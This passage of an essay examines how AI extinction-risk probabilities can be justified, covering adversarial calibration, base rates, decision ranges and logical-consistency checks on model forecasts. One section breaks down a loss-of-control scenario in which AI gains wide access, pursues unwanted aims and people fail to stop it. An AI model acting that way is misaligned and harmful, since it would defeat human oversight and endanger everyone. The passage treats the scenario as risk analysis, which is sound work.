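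Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that calibration is possible without any such beliefs. An opponent who controls the weather could make a forecaster miscalibrated if the forecaster followed a fixed rule. The opponent would work out each forecast in advance, make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50%, and keep it dry otherwise. Foster and Vohra's forecaster avoids this by choosing its forecasts partly at random.

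In one simple version, suppose the 40% forecasts have been too low, because it rained on more than 40% of those days, and the 50% forecasts have been too high, because it rained on fewer than 50% of those days. The forecaster picks one of the two forecasts at random, with probabilities chosen so that the expected effect on the total error is small whether or not it rains. With enough days and a fine enough scale, the calibration gap becomes arbitrarily small, even against an opponent who knows the method.

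This forecaster uses no knowledge of weather, so good calibration by itself is weak evidence of understanding. The method also relies on daily outcomes to correct its forecasts. A single forecast of extinction has no earlier errors to correct and no later forecasts to improve.

Combining the extinction forecast with others doesn't show whether it is well calibrated. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on 9,999 resolved questions and then gives one forecast of extinction. That forecast can change the average gap between confidence and outcomes by at most 1 in 10,000, so the model's overall calibration score would look excellent whether the forecast was 0.1% or 50%.

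### What could justify an unscored probability?

One answer is to start from base rates in wider classes, such as past technologies or past extinctions. The tournament offers some support for this, because individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. They failed partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow trends. The no-change rule does well until something unprecedented happens, so it fails in the most important case.

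Another approach is to break the catastrophe into steps and check as many of them as possible. In a simple model, AI surpasses people at research, someone gives it wide access, it pursues aims that people don't want, people fail to stop it, and the damage is permanent. If each step has a probability of 30% to 70% given the earlier ones, the risk is between 0.2% and 17%. Once the first three steps have happened, the range is 9% to 49%, so the highest estimate is about five times the lowest instead of about 70 times.

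Some early steps are easy to watch for. Sarma and colleagues suggest tracking whether AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, and whether it automates more than half of AI research. The last steps are the hardest to test, because nobody can safely rehearse a permanent loss of control. This kind of model also covers only the routes its author thought of, so its total may be too low.

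When the evidence can't support a single number, giving a range is more honest, and the range is sometimes enough for a decision. Suppose a safeguard would certainly prevent the catastrophe and costs 1% as much as the catastrophe would. It is worth buying if the risk is above 1%, so a range of 3% to 16% justifies buying it, but a range of 0.1% to 50% leaves the decision open because it includes risks above and below 1%. A range can also be wrong. Kauk's models gave intervals that were supposed to contain the true probability 90% of the time, but no one can observe that probability to check how often they did.

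Sarma and colleagues recommend relying less on the probabilities and preparing for several plausible and serious scenarios, as military planners do for wars they think unlikely. This works well for cheap preparations that help in many scenarios. For expensive ones, planners still have to decide which scenarios to spend money on, and for that they need at least a rough idea of how likely each scenario is.

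Many Bayesians hold that a probability needs no track record. On their view, it expresses how strongly someone believes something, and the person is rational as long as their beliefs fit together and change properly with new evidence. This is appealing because people have to act before the evidence is in. A government that refuses to estimate the risk still chooses how much to spend on reducing it. But coherent people who start from very different beliefs and see little evidence can go on disagreeing almost without limit, so one person's estimate of 10% can be rational without giving anyone else a reason to adopt it.

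### What consistency checks establish

Consistency is the one property of catastrophe forecasts that researchers can test today. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, use three rules:

- The probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%.
- The probabilities of a full set of mutually exclusive outcomes must also add up to 100%.
- An event can't be more likely than a broader event that includes it. For example, extinction by 2050 can't be more likely than extinction by 2100.

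Forecasts that break these rules must contain an error. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to an event happening and 60% to it not happening. Exactly one will occur, so the squared errors will add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If the model had given 50% to each, they would add up to 0.50 whatever happened, so the inconsistent forecasts are certain to score worse than a consistent alternative.

Forecasts can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Yuan and colleagues tried several ways of making GPT-5.1's forecasts consistent. A language model with no additional training removed every inconsistency they measured, but made the Brier score on the original questions 4% worse. They also trained a model on resolved questions and let it read the reasoning behind each forecast. This model removed most of the inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 9%. Its training used real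 outcomes, which aren't available for questions about extinction.

A forecaster can also be consistent and badly wrong. Suppose it rains one day in ten in a desert, but a forecaster there says every day that there is a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of none. The two probabilities add up to 100%, but the rain forecasts are 80 points too high and have a Brier score of 0.73, far worse than always saying 50%. Comparing the forecasts with the weather would reveal the mistake within weeks.

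It might never become obvious whether a model's confidence about extinction is calibrated. Suppose a model puts the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 10%, with 6% from loss of control and 4% from all other causes. It puts the risk by 2050 at 4%, and the chance of avoiding extinction from AI through 2100 at 90%. Another model divides each risk by 100 and puts the chance of avoiding extinction at 99.9%. Both sets of estimates pass every consistency check, although the first model's risk estimates are a hundred times the second's.
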